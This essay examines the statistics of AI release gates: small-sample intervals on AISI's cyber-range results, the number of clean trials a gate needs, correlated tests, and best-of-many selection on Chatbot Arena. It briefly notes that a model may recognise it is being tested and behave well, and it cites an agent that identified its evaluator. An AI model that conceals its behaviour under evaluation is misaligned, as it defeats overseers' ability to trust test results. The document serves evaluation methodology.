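For the network test, a developer could release a model whose success rate is clearly below 30%, hold back one clearly above 50%, and put extra safeguards on anything in between. Four successes in 10 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%, which includes both thresholds, so the developer should keep testing. If the model then succeeds in 80 of 200 runs, the interval is about 33% to 47%. The success rate is still 40%, but the interval now lies entirely between the thresholds. More runs are unlikely to change the decision,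 so the developer should add the safeguards and stop testing.

A decision to test further still requires a standard of proof, because somebody has to decide what happens to the model in the meantime. In EnterpriseVal, the published algorithm marks the measure as needing more data but still returns a decision, which is a rejection because it uses the less favourable end of the interval. This is the right default for an unreleased model with possible catastrophic uses. For a model that millions of people already rely on, it may be better to keep the service running with stronger safeguards while testing continues.

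Repeating the same kind of test may also be useless. Kaur calculates that, with an L of 100 and even prior odds, it would take more than 92,000 clean results to rule out a harm that occurs once in 10,000 prompts. The developer would probably learn more from a different test, such as a team of skilled attackers or a trial with human users. It should ask for more testing only if it can name a result that would change its decision.

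### The objection to open-ended precaution

Critics of precaution can object that nobody can prove a model completely safe, so a temporary restriction with no end date becomes a ban. Companies' records give this some support. Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold, but it set no date for deciding. OpenAI repeated its precautionary biology rating for GPT-5 in almost the same words it had used for ChatGPT agent, and GPT-5.3-Codex was still rated High in biology seven months after ChatGPT agent's rating. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was unsure how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it merely treated that way, a distinction that stops mattering if the company never has to settle the question.

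Customers could use all of the models in these cases, so "ban" is the wrong word. An unnecessary classifier that stays on for a year will annoy some users and sometimes obstruct a biologist's work, but most users will never notice it. The objection is much stronger when a government or developer withholds the whole model.

The cost rule helps here because L depends on how long the restriction will last. Suppose a false clearance does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary two-week delay. If the harm from delay grows in proportion to its length, a 100-week hold does 50 times as much harm as a two-week hold, and L falls to 2. A 1% chance of danger is enough to justify the two-week hold, but the 100-week hold requires a chance of about 33%. Officials who have only a suspicion can therefore justify a short hold but not a long one.

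Officials could try to get around this by renewing a two-week hold fifty times. Each renewal would seem minor, but together they would add up to the long hold that the evidence didn't support. A renewal should therefore count as short only if a test under way could change the decision before the next deadline. Otherwise, officials should judge it as an indefinite hold, with the lower L that goes with one.

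Officials should have to decide by the deadline whether to lift the restriction, rather than let it end or continue automatically. If it ended automatically, a developer that expected bad results could delay the tests by sending the wrong version or answering questions slowly. If it continued automatically, officials would have no reason to hurry. It is better for officials to name, on the first day, the test they need, who will run it, the result that would lift the restriction and the date by which they will decide. If the result is still unclear on that date, they can release the model to a small group of vetted users, where a mistake would do less harm, or extend the hold if they can show that the evidence meets the standard for a longer one. The deadline should be extended for time lost because the developer withheld access, but not for time lost because the government had too few testers.

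## What a small number of test runs can show

The tests that officials order during a hold often consist of only a few runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) typically gives a model between 5 and 15 runs on a simulated network attack that would take a human expert many hours. That is enough to detect a very large difference between two models, but too few to measure a moderate one. A danger that appears in one run in twenty will probably not show up.

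### Three in ten, then six in ten

In AISI's simulation "The Last Ones", a model has to take over a company network in 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and that no earlier model had completed it. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed it in 6 of 10. A developer that withheld any model with 5 or more successes in 10 attempts would have released the first version and withheld the second.

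An exact 95% interval gives the range of long-run success rates that fit a test result. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval is about 7% to 65%. The lower end is the rate at which 3 or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. For 6 successes in 10 runs, the interval is about 26% to 88%, so every rate between 26% and 65% fits both results.

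Fisher's exact test compares the two versions directly. If they were equally good, and 9 of the 20 attempts were going to succeed whichever version made them, chance would split the successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time (a two-sided p-value of 0.37). If the first version still succeeded 3 times, the second would have needed at least 9 successes in 10 attempts to bring the p-value below 0.05.

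Two versions may differ in quality even when the test result is compatible with chance. If their true success rates were 30% and 60%, a comparison with ten runs of each would find a significant difference only about 12% of the time. To find it 80% of the time, AISI would need between 40 and 50 runs of each version. A developer could therefore double a model's success rate and still truthfully report that its test found no significant change.

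*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends a Bayesian comparison for small tests. The method treats every success rate as equally likely for each version, then updates on the runs. For 3 and 6 successes in 10 runs, it gives about a 90% probability that the newer version is better. This doesn't contradict the p-value, which describes how often chance would produce a gap at least this large if there were no difference. But an official who saw only "p = 0.37" could easily miss the likely improvement and conclude that nothing had changed.

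Other tests also suggest an improvement. The newer version also finished a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had failed to finish. Epoch AI describes the earlier version as very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and the newer one as much stronger, although its judgement seems to rest partly on AISI's results. The improvement was probably real, but the two scores on The Last Ones alone could not have established it.

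### When every attempt fails

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten attempts at The Last Ones and finished none. To find the highest success rate that reasonably fits this result, an evaluator can look for the rate p at which ten failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the upper bound on its true success rate is about 26%. This is a one-sided 95% bound, which puts the whole 5% chance of error at the top end. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had only five attempts with the full computing budget, which leaves an upper bound of 45%.

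For larger tests, statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983. After n trials with no events, the upper bound is about 3/n. The rule works because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np) when p is small, and e^(−3) is almost exactly 5%. The bound is about 3% after 100 such trials and about 1% after 300. With ten trials, the shortcut gives 30%, a little above the exact figure.

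One success is enough to show that a model can do something under the test's conditions, so Mythos Preview's first completed run showed that it could finish. Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs and Opus 4.6 finished 0 of 10, but with a p-value of 0.21, that difference doesn't establish that Mythos Preview was more likely to finish. The average number of steps completed is better evidence. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

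Counting completed steps gets more information from each run because it distinguishes a model that stops at step 30 from one that stops at step 5. But ten runs of 32 steps are not equivalent to 320 independent trials, because a model that gets stuck at step 12 can't try most of the later steps. A single obstacle can therefore lower its count by twenty steps.

The upper bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. An attacker who paid for more tokens might succeed more than 26% of the time with a model that failed all ten of AISI's runs.

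### Choosing an interval

Many evaluators use a simpler interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It is based on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. The table compares this normal approximation with the exact interval and the Wilson interval, another method designed for success rates.

| Result | Exact 95% interval | Wilson interval | Normal approximation |
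|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 0% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 11% to 60% | 2% to 58% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% | 30% to 90% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% | 76% to 100% | 100% to 100% |

The normal approximation fails worst when every run has the same outcome. After ten failures, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the evaluator knew that the model could never succeed. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results, has the same problem because resampling ten failures can only produce ten failures.

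Bowyer and colleagues measured the methods' error rates by simulating thousands of tests of models with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals performed well in tests as small as three questions. The exact interval contains the true rate at least as often as stated, but it is usually wider than necessary. Fisher's test is similarly conservative.

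The choice of interval method can change a gate decision. Suppose a gate requires the upper end of the 95% interval for a model's success rate on a dangerous task to be below 30%. A model that fails the task in all ten runs meets this requirement with the Wilson interval but not with the exact one. The developer should therefore name its method before the test. For a severe danger, the exact interval seems worth its extra width because it errs toward more testing.

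### When a dozen runs are enough

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. An infrastructure fault cut short one more run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

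A small sample is enough here. Twelve successes in 12 runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network above 74%. Three failures by Sol would have been enough to show that it was worse. If the two models were equally good, the failures would all fall on Sol's side by chance only once in 455 times. An evaluator that expects differences this large can use just a few runs.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to more runs. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 for a GPT-6.2 Astra run. At that price, a hundred runs would cost about $17,000. Time could be a bigger problem. GPT-6 Astra's median run took almost 43 hours, so an institute with 12 days before a release could complete only six such runs in a row. To complete a hundred, it would need to operate many copies of the network at once.

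The test's main fault was that AISI had misconfigured the network's router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer computers. More runs would have measured the success rate on this easier version more precisely, but they would not have fixed the fault. The simulation also had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons. A deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

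### How many clean results a gate needs

Network attacks are an easy case for small samples because the dangerous models succeed often. A model that gives dangerous advice once in a thousand requests is much harder to catch. Kaur calculates how much a test with no harmful answers should change an evaluator's mind about such a model.

Let p be the rate at which an unsafe model gives harmful answers, and suppose that an acceptable model does so at some fraction r of that rate. The probability of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)^n for the unsafe model and (1 − rp)^n for the acceptable one. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

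likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

At p = 1% and r = 0.5, each clean answer multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by about 0.995. One answer tells the evaluator almost nothing, but 915 of them reduce the odds a hundredfold. To find the number of trials for any other case, an evaluator can solve for n:

n ≥ ln(τ) / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]

Here τ is the highest likelihood ratio that allows release, for example 0.01 with even prior odds and a cost ratio of 100. When p is small, n is close to −ln(τ) / [p(1 − r)], so a harm ten times rarer requires about ten times as many trials. The table gives Kaur's figures for three standards.

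| Harm rate of an unsafe model | Clean trials needed to miss it less than 5% of the time | To cut the odds tenfold | To cut the odds 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A clean result on it is good evidence against a harm rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would produce one only 0.5% of the time. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would produce a clean result 59% of the time. If evaluators can run at most 100,000 trials, Kaur finds that no clean result can halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000. Evaluators would need another kind of evidence for those harms.

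Under the formula, a test with one harmful answer can be evidence that a model is acceptable. If an unsafe model has a harm rate of 1%, it should give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, while an acceptable model should give between two and three. A single harmful answer therefore reduces the odds that the model is unsafe about sevenfold. If the unsafe model's harm rate is 0.1%, one harmful answer raises those odds by about half. Blocking a model after any harmful answer makes sense only if the acceptable harm rate is close to zero, so a developer has to state that rate before anyone can interpret the count.

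### What the floors assume

Kaur's acceptable rate is half the unsafe rate, because safety reports commonly claim a 50% reduction. With an unsafe rate of 1% and the same hundredfold standard, the evaluator would need 509 clean trials if the acceptable rate were 0.1%, and 4,562 if it were 0.9%. A developer could cut its testing by almost half by replacing Kaur's acceptable rate with the stricter 0.1%, but the claim would be harder to satisfy with a real model.

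The scoring rule must also stay the same throughout. If one grader counts borderline answers as harmful and another doesn't, they will report different harm rates for the same model. A stricter rule can make a rare harm common enough to measure, and Kaur considers this one of the few ways to measure such a harm with an ordinary benchmark. But the evaluator then has to set the acceptable rate for the stricter rule, since some of the answers it counts as harmful may be fairly harmless.

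The trials must be approximately independent, and this assumption is the most likely to fail. A model might recognise that it is being tested and behave well throughout. Ten thousand clean answers would then reflect a single decision by the model and be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Such recognition is realistic. In April 2026, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform, and the agent identified the institute by name despite countermeasures.

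Finally, a clean result on the test prompts places no limit on the harm rate for different prompts. Kaur found that prompts in two public benchmarks resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, though, whereas a set of harmful requests is supposed to resemble what attackers write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check whether it does.

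### One skilled attack in place of thousands of prompts

The floors apply to a fixed list of prompts that rarely distinguishes an unsafe model from an acceptable one. Kaur's skilled team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed attack by that team is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%.

Each whole attack counts as one trial. If an expert sends a model a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, those messages make up a single trial because they depend on each other. A second trial requires a different person to start again without shared notes. Counting the messages separately would treat one attack as a hundred independent tests.

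Evaluators also need to verify that the team breaks 90% of unsafe models. Kaur recommends testing the team on a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous capability. But if the team breaks 9 out of 10 such models, the exact interval for its success rate still runs from about 55% to almost 100%. If the true rate is 55%, a failed attack only halves the odds that a new model is unsafe, while at 90% it divides them by nine. The team's success rate against acceptable models is even harder to estimate, because the evaluator must first be sure that those models are acceptable.

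AISI now has good positive controls for Zero Energy, because the Astra models have taken over the network. Before they did, a failed run could have meant that the network was impossible to take over or that the harness didn't work. A new model as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra, with a success rate of at least 74%, would fail three runs in a row less than 2% of the time. Three failures would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the new model was weaker on this network, as long as AISI had put the same effort into elicitation.

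### Ten runs on one network or one run on ten

All of these calculations count runs, but a gate is usually meant to predict what a model can do on networks that the testers never built. The uncertainty in that prediction has two sources:

variance of the score = (variance between tasks) / (number of tasks) + (variance between runs) / (number of tasks × runs per task)

Suppose a model succeeds half the time on average, but its success rate varies from network to network with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. After ten runs on one network, the score has a standard deviation of about 33 points around the true average. Another 90 runs on that network would reduce it only to about 30 points, because they don't average out the differences between networks. One run on each of ten networks would reduce it to about 16 points.

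NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the fixed questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which covers all similar questions. The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its statistics paper, explains that intervals based on this standard error are valid for generalised accuracy but needlessly wide for benchmark accuracy. If a model always solves five tasks in a test and always fails the other five, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, with no uncertainty. The usual method would still give an interval of about 19% to 81%, which is reasonable only for generalised accuracy.

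Running each question several times can narrow the interval for generalised accuracy, up to a point. Evaluators can also use a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. This narrows the intervals but requires extra assumptions about how abilities and difficulties vary. When NIST applied it to GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the AI models. An evaluator who relies on human judgement to pick tasks of medium difficulty may therefore get a set that is easy or very hard for the AI model.

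AISI has few long tasks on which to base its estimates of how long a cyber task a model can complete. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. If those six were a random sample of long tasks, a model that fails more than a third of such tasks could still get that result, however many times AISI repeated the six. AISI rightly resamples both tasks and runs when it calculates its uncertainty, and it says that a larger set of tasks could move the estimates in either direction. It also had only two simulated networks at the time and didn't use them for these estimates.

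### Questions that share a source

A test with many tasks may provide less evidence than it seems to, because evaluators often write several versions of one question or take several tasks from the same piece of software. A model that can solve one of these can probably solve the others, so evaluators learn less from each additional one than they would from an unrelated task.

Survey statisticians measure the information lost to correlated results with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions from each source and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives a rough effective sample size. With 25 questions per source and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 questions give about as much information as 294 independent ones.

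Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much a small maths model's score varied between sets of 100 school maths problems generated from templates. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when every problem in a set came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates gave about as much information as 13 unrelated ones.

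An official could not detect this loss from the width of the ordinary interval. The interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in both cases, but the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

Software tasks were less alike. In SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 projects, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random. Cybersecurity tests could fall anywhere between these two cases. Ten networks that differ only in their passwords would probably behave like the maths templates, while ten with different software and defences might behave more like the programming tasks.

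Evaluators can correct the interval if they know how similar the questions are, but they can't learn this from a test that draws on very few sources. When all the tasks came from one project, resampling whole projects produced intervals that never contained the true score, because there was no other project to draw. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from other questions or from earlier systems' results and widened the interval to match, which brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% for ordinary scores. Results from ten earlier systems were enough to predict the loss of precision for a typical new one, so a testing institute could plan its next evaluation from results it already has.

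It also matters whether published results count prompts or responses. Kaur points to Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. The exact confidence interval for that rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. A reader can therefore estimate how many prompts are risky, but not how often a user would receive a harmful response.

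### A release gate in simulation

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) tests how small samples affect release decisions. The gate compares new and old versions of company assistants that answer questions from internal documents, and a high score is good. The researchers simulated versions whose true quality they knew, so they could count the gate's mistakes.

The old version passed about 86.5% of cases on average. In every type of case, the new version was 5 percentage points worse, the same or 5 points better. Each test had between 20 and 200 cases, and the researchers repeated every combination 1,000 times. The gate calculated the probability that the new version was more than 3 points worse. It blocked the new version if that probability was at least 80% and sent the version to a human reviewer if the probability was between 40% and 80%.

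| Cases per test | Unchanged versions sent to review | Unchanged versions blocked | Worse versions released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38.3% | 10.3% | 33.0% |
| 30 | 38.1% | 9.2% | 35.1% |
| 50 | 31.7% | 7.6% | 34.5% |
| 100 | 25.2% | 4.8% | 29.9% |
| 200 | 21.1% | 2.7% | 22.2% |

With 20 cases, the gate blocked almost half of the unchanged versions and released a third of those that had got worse. Going from 20 to 50 cases reduced the false alarms but not the rate of bad releases. Even with 200 cases, the gate blocked about one in four unchanged versions and released more than one in five of those that had got worse.

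A simple rule that released any version scoring no more than 3 points below the old one was less safe, releasing 29% to 42% of the worse versions, but it stopped fewer good ones. When Zeloni and colleagues raised their own gate's review threshold from 40% to 50%, it produced fewer false alarms but released up to 44% of the worse versions.

A false alarm in this system usually means that a consultant has to look at the results, which is a modest burden. The burden would be much greater if review delayed a frontier model by a month. A 5-point drop is small, while the gap between Sol and Astra on Zero Energy was about as large as possible. Small tests are therefore better suited to catching a large jump between generations of models than to detecting a slight weakening of safeguards after a routine update.

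For that second task, the usual formula suggests about 660 cases per version to detect a drop from 86.5% to 81.5% four times in five, with a 5% rate of false alarms. This assumes, as the simulated gate did, that the two versions are tested on different cases. Testing both on the same cases and comparing the results case by case would normally require fewer, because a question that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other.

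## Several tests and repeated attempts

Most gates combine several tests, and most developers test a model more than once before releasing it. A good model is more likely to fail by chance when it must pass more tests, and repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad model will eventually pass by chance.

### Passing every test

Tests are usually combined by requiring a model to pass all of them. Pollanen (2026) calculates the downside of this rule in *The Price of Correlated Tests*. Candidates are either acceptable or unacceptable, and passing a test means getting a result that favours release. A model therefore passes a dangerous-capability test by failing the task.

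The calculation needs four inputs. The miss rate is the chance that an unacceptable model passes a given test, and the false-alarm rate is the chance that an acceptable model fails it. The other two are the number of unacceptable models for each acceptable one among the candidates, and the correlation between the tests. Pollanen's main example has a miss rate of 30%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and 100 unacceptable models for each acceptable one. The target is 99% reliability, meaning that a model that clears the gate has a 99% chance of being acceptable.

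Suppose there are 10 good candidates and 1,000 bad ones. A single test would pass about 300 of the bad models and 9 or 10 of the good ones, so only 3% of the models that passed would be acceptable. If the tests are independent, each further test passes 30% of the remaining bad models and 95% of the remaining good ones. After k tests:

reliability = 1 / [1 + 100 × (0.3 / 0.95)^k]

Seven tests give 97% and eight give 99%. On average, 0.07 bad models and 6.6 good ones pass all eight, so reaching the target means rejecting a third of the good models.

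The number of tests needed depends heavily on the ratio of bad candidates to good ones. With one bad model for each good one, four independent tests would be enough. A developer deciding about one finished model may be closer to that ratio, while a team choosing among hundreds of versions from its training runs could be closer to Pollanen's.

### When tests make the same mistakes

Tests are rarely independent, because a flaw that one hacking test misses will often escape a similar one. Pollanen represents this by giving each model a hidden score on each test:

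hidden score = √ρ × (factor shared by all tests) + √(1 − ρ) × (noise in this test)

The factor and the noise both follow a standard normal distribution, and the model passes if its score is above a cut-off chosen to give the right error rate. For a bad model, the shared factor represents how hard its flaw is for the tests as a group to detect. The correlation ρ is 0 if the tests' errors are independent and approaches 1 if the tests all make the same errors.

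If the tests are independent, a bad model that has passed one test has a 30% chance of passing the next. At a correlation of 0.5, that chance is about 52%, and it rises with each further pass because the remaining bad models are increasingly those with flaws these tests can't detect.

| Correlation between tests | Tests needed for 99% reliability | Good models kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
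| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 9.7% |

No developer will write 5,182 tests for one requirement, and one that did would reject nine out of ten good models. Adding more tests of the same kind is therefore a poor way to deal with correlation, and a different kind of test would probably help more.

A developer can also let models fail a few tests. An r-of-k gate clears any model that passes at least r of its k tests. With 20 independent tests, a 15-of-20 gate reaches 99.6% reliability and clears almost every good model, while a gate that requires passing all 20 clears only 36% of them. If the correlation between tests is 0.1, a 34-of-40 gate still meets the target and clears 97% of good models. But at 0.3, no gate with 10, 20 or 40 tests meets the target, and a gate with 80 tests meets it only if models must pass them all.

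Pollanen proves that each extra required pass raises reliability if the correlation is the same for good and bad models. A team that looks only at reliability will therefore always choose pass-all, however many good models it rejects. Pollanen proposes setting the target first, then choosing the most lenient gate that meets it. If no gate does, the team should say so rather than treat the strictest one as good enough.

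These are calculations from assumed error rates, not measurements of real gates. They also assume that one shared factor links all the tests. A real set of tests might contain several groups, with strong correlation within each group and little between them.

### A sweep of 500 checkpoints

Pollanen also works through a release decision. A team has 500 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during its training runs, and expects 10 to be acceptable. It has 12 tests with the same error rates as before and assumes a correlation of 0.2. The table shows what happens if that assumption is right and if the correlation is really 0.4.

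| Gate | Reliability at 0.2 | Bad models cleared at 0.2 | Reliability at 0.4 | Bad models cleared at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 12 | 57% | 7.2 | 27% | 25.7 |
| 11 of 12 | 79% | 2.3 | 40% | 12.8 |
| 12 of 12 | 94% | 0.4 | 62% | 4.3 |

The team can't reach 99% with these tests even if its assumption is right. With a pass-all gate, it can expect to clear about six good checkpoints and 0.4 bad ones. It might reasonably decide that 94% is good enough for a low-risk product, but it should record that it has lowered the standard.

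If the correlation is 0.4, the same gate clears about seven good checkpoints and four bad ones. Each of the eleven would have twelve passes, so the team could not tell from those results that four were unacceptable. To reach 99%, the team would need 22 tests at a correlation of 0.2 and 216 at 0.4.

### Measuring the inputs

The team has to measure the correlation separately among models it knows to be acceptable and among models it knows to be unacceptable. It needs the same two groups to estimate the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. It can't estimate the correlation from a public table of benchmark scores, because strong models do well on most benchmarks and weak ones do badly, so the scores are correlated even if the tests make unrelated mistakes.

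The team could instead measure how often the whole gate clears bad models, without modelling correlation, but this takes a lot of data. Suppose the team wants 95% confidence that reliability is at least 99%, with 100 bad models for each good one, and is choosing from a shortlist of 20 gates. Pollanen calculates that if the gate keeps at least 30% of good models, the team would need about 221,000 bad models, and the gate would have to stop every one of them. If the gate may keep as few as 9.7% of good models, the number rises to about 682,000. Choosing a single gate in advance would reduce the first figure to about 122,000, which is still impractical.

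Nobody has 122,000 frontier models with known flaws. Checkpoints from the same training run are easy to produce, but they are too similar to count as independent examples. For frontier models, an official can use Pollanen's formulas to see how a decision depends on its assumptions, but can't expect to prove 99% reliability this way.

### Overlapping tests and separate requirements

A lenient gate makes sense only if all its tests measure the same requirement. If a model must both be poor at hacking and refuse to help with biological weapons, passing four hacking tests can't make up for failing a biology test. Pollanen excludes such cases from the r-of-k rule and says that the model must pass a separate check for each mandatory requirement.

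A developer can combine the two rules by allowing a few failed tests within each requirement but still requiring the model to meet every requirement. Suppose there are six requirements with five independent tests each, and each test wrongly fails a good model 5% of the time. If a model must pass all 30 tests, only 21% of good models get through. If it must pass at least four of the five tests for every requirement, 87% do. But if each test misses a violation 30% of the time, a model that violates one requirement passes that requirement's tests about 3% of the time under the combined rule, compared with 0.2% if it must pass all five. For the most dangerous capabilities, the developer may prefer to require a pass on every test.

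When tests look for danger, requiring a model to pass all of them before it is rated dangerous makes a release gate lenient, though the rule can look strict. OpenAI treated passing all three of its hacking tests as necessary for a High rating in cybersecurity. For release, this is a 1-of-3 gate, because failing any one test can keep a model at the lower rating. If each test misses one High model in ten, and the tests are independent, at least one of the three will miss a given High model about 27% of the time. OpenAI also considers other evidence, which may catch some of these mistakes.

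### Trying again

Letting a developer repeat a test until its model passes creates another 1-of-k gate, with k limited only by how many times the developer is willing to try. A bad model with a 20% chance of passing by luck has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of passing at least once in five independent tries.

The same problem arises when a developer repeats a whole dangerous-capability test to get a low score. Under the earlier rule, which holds back any model with at least 5 break-ins in 10 runs, a model with a true success rate of 50% passes 38% of the time. If the developer does the whole test three times and reports only the lowest score, the model passes 76% of the time.

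Banning repeated tests altogether would be wrong. Attackers can try more than once, so a tester who wants to know whether a model can ever do something dangerous should give it several attempts and count even one success as showing that it can. A developer may also have a good reason to repeat a test, such as a server crash. The tester should then report both results and the reason, so readers can check whether the developer repeats tests only when it dislikes the score.

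### The best of 27 versions

A developer can get the same advantage by testing many versions of a model once each and keeping the one with the best score. If the versions are equally good, the best score is due to luck. When errors follow a bell curve, the best of 10 equal versions will on average score about 1.5 standard errors above its true level, and the best of 27 about 2. Pollanen's reliability figures don't cover this case either, because they describe a typical model that clears the gate, not the top scorer picked afterwards from the models that cleared it.

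The best-known case comes from Chatbot Arena, LMArena's ranking of models by visitors' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions under anonymous names. It counted 27 from Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. It found none from academic laboratories. A developer could see all its private scores and then release whichever version it preferred. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed that Cohere had submitted several models to it.

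Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to measure the effect of luck. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, pointing out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that picks the best of several scores benefits from this noise. The intervals imply a standard error of roughly 11 points, so if Meta's 27 versions had been equally good and each had a similar error, the best would have scored about 22 points too high on average.

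The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues put the gain in their simulation at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena said the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and that in its own analysis it found a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 11 points means winning about 52% of votes, and a lead of 100 points means 64%.

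Part of this disagreement is about what to count. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note on the simulation, distinguishes between choosing a version that is truly better and choosing one that scored well by luck. It argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is a good point, because a developer that tests 27 versions and releases the best one may really have a better product. For a deployment gate, though, choosing the best of many versions works only if the test measures what the gate is for, since the version that visitors like best might also refuse fewer dangerous requests.

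Private tests also show developers what visitors to the site ask. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the site's prompts by testing one version and 19.4% by testing three. When they trained a small model on Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result may not apply to the live site. Even so, a developer that has seen a large sample of visitors' prompts should find it easier to please them in later tests.

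### What Arena changed

LMArena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. It had also published only the score of the version a developer released, to try to stop developers from reporting their highest private score. But a developer can still release the version that scored highest. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by LMArena's answer, which he thought skipped over the paper's point.

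The policy has since become clearer. The text LMArena (2025) published in September expressly lets developers test several versions. Under it, scores from pre-release votes stay preliminary until enough new votes have come in. Seven months later, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) added that developers who want a score listed at an early release on the site must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one they will release to the public. Arena removes the model if it turns out to differ.

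Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to set a public limit on private tests, such as three at a time for each developer. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in late October 2026, includes neither measure. Developers can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun, but they can withdraw an unreleased model, whose results Arena gives them privately. The only limit on the number of versions is the capacity of Arena's system.

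New votes reduce the effect of luck. If a score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes and Arena then adds 2,000 fair votes, the excess falls to about 7 points. If Arena used only the new votes, the excess would disappear. Readers would still not know whether a developer had tested 2 versions or 40, but Arena could easily publish the number of versions tested next to each score.

The developer has to correct for luck before a model passes a deployment gate, because after that the model is already in use. Leaderboard operators, by contrast, can wait for votes that come in after release.

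### Stopping when the result looks good

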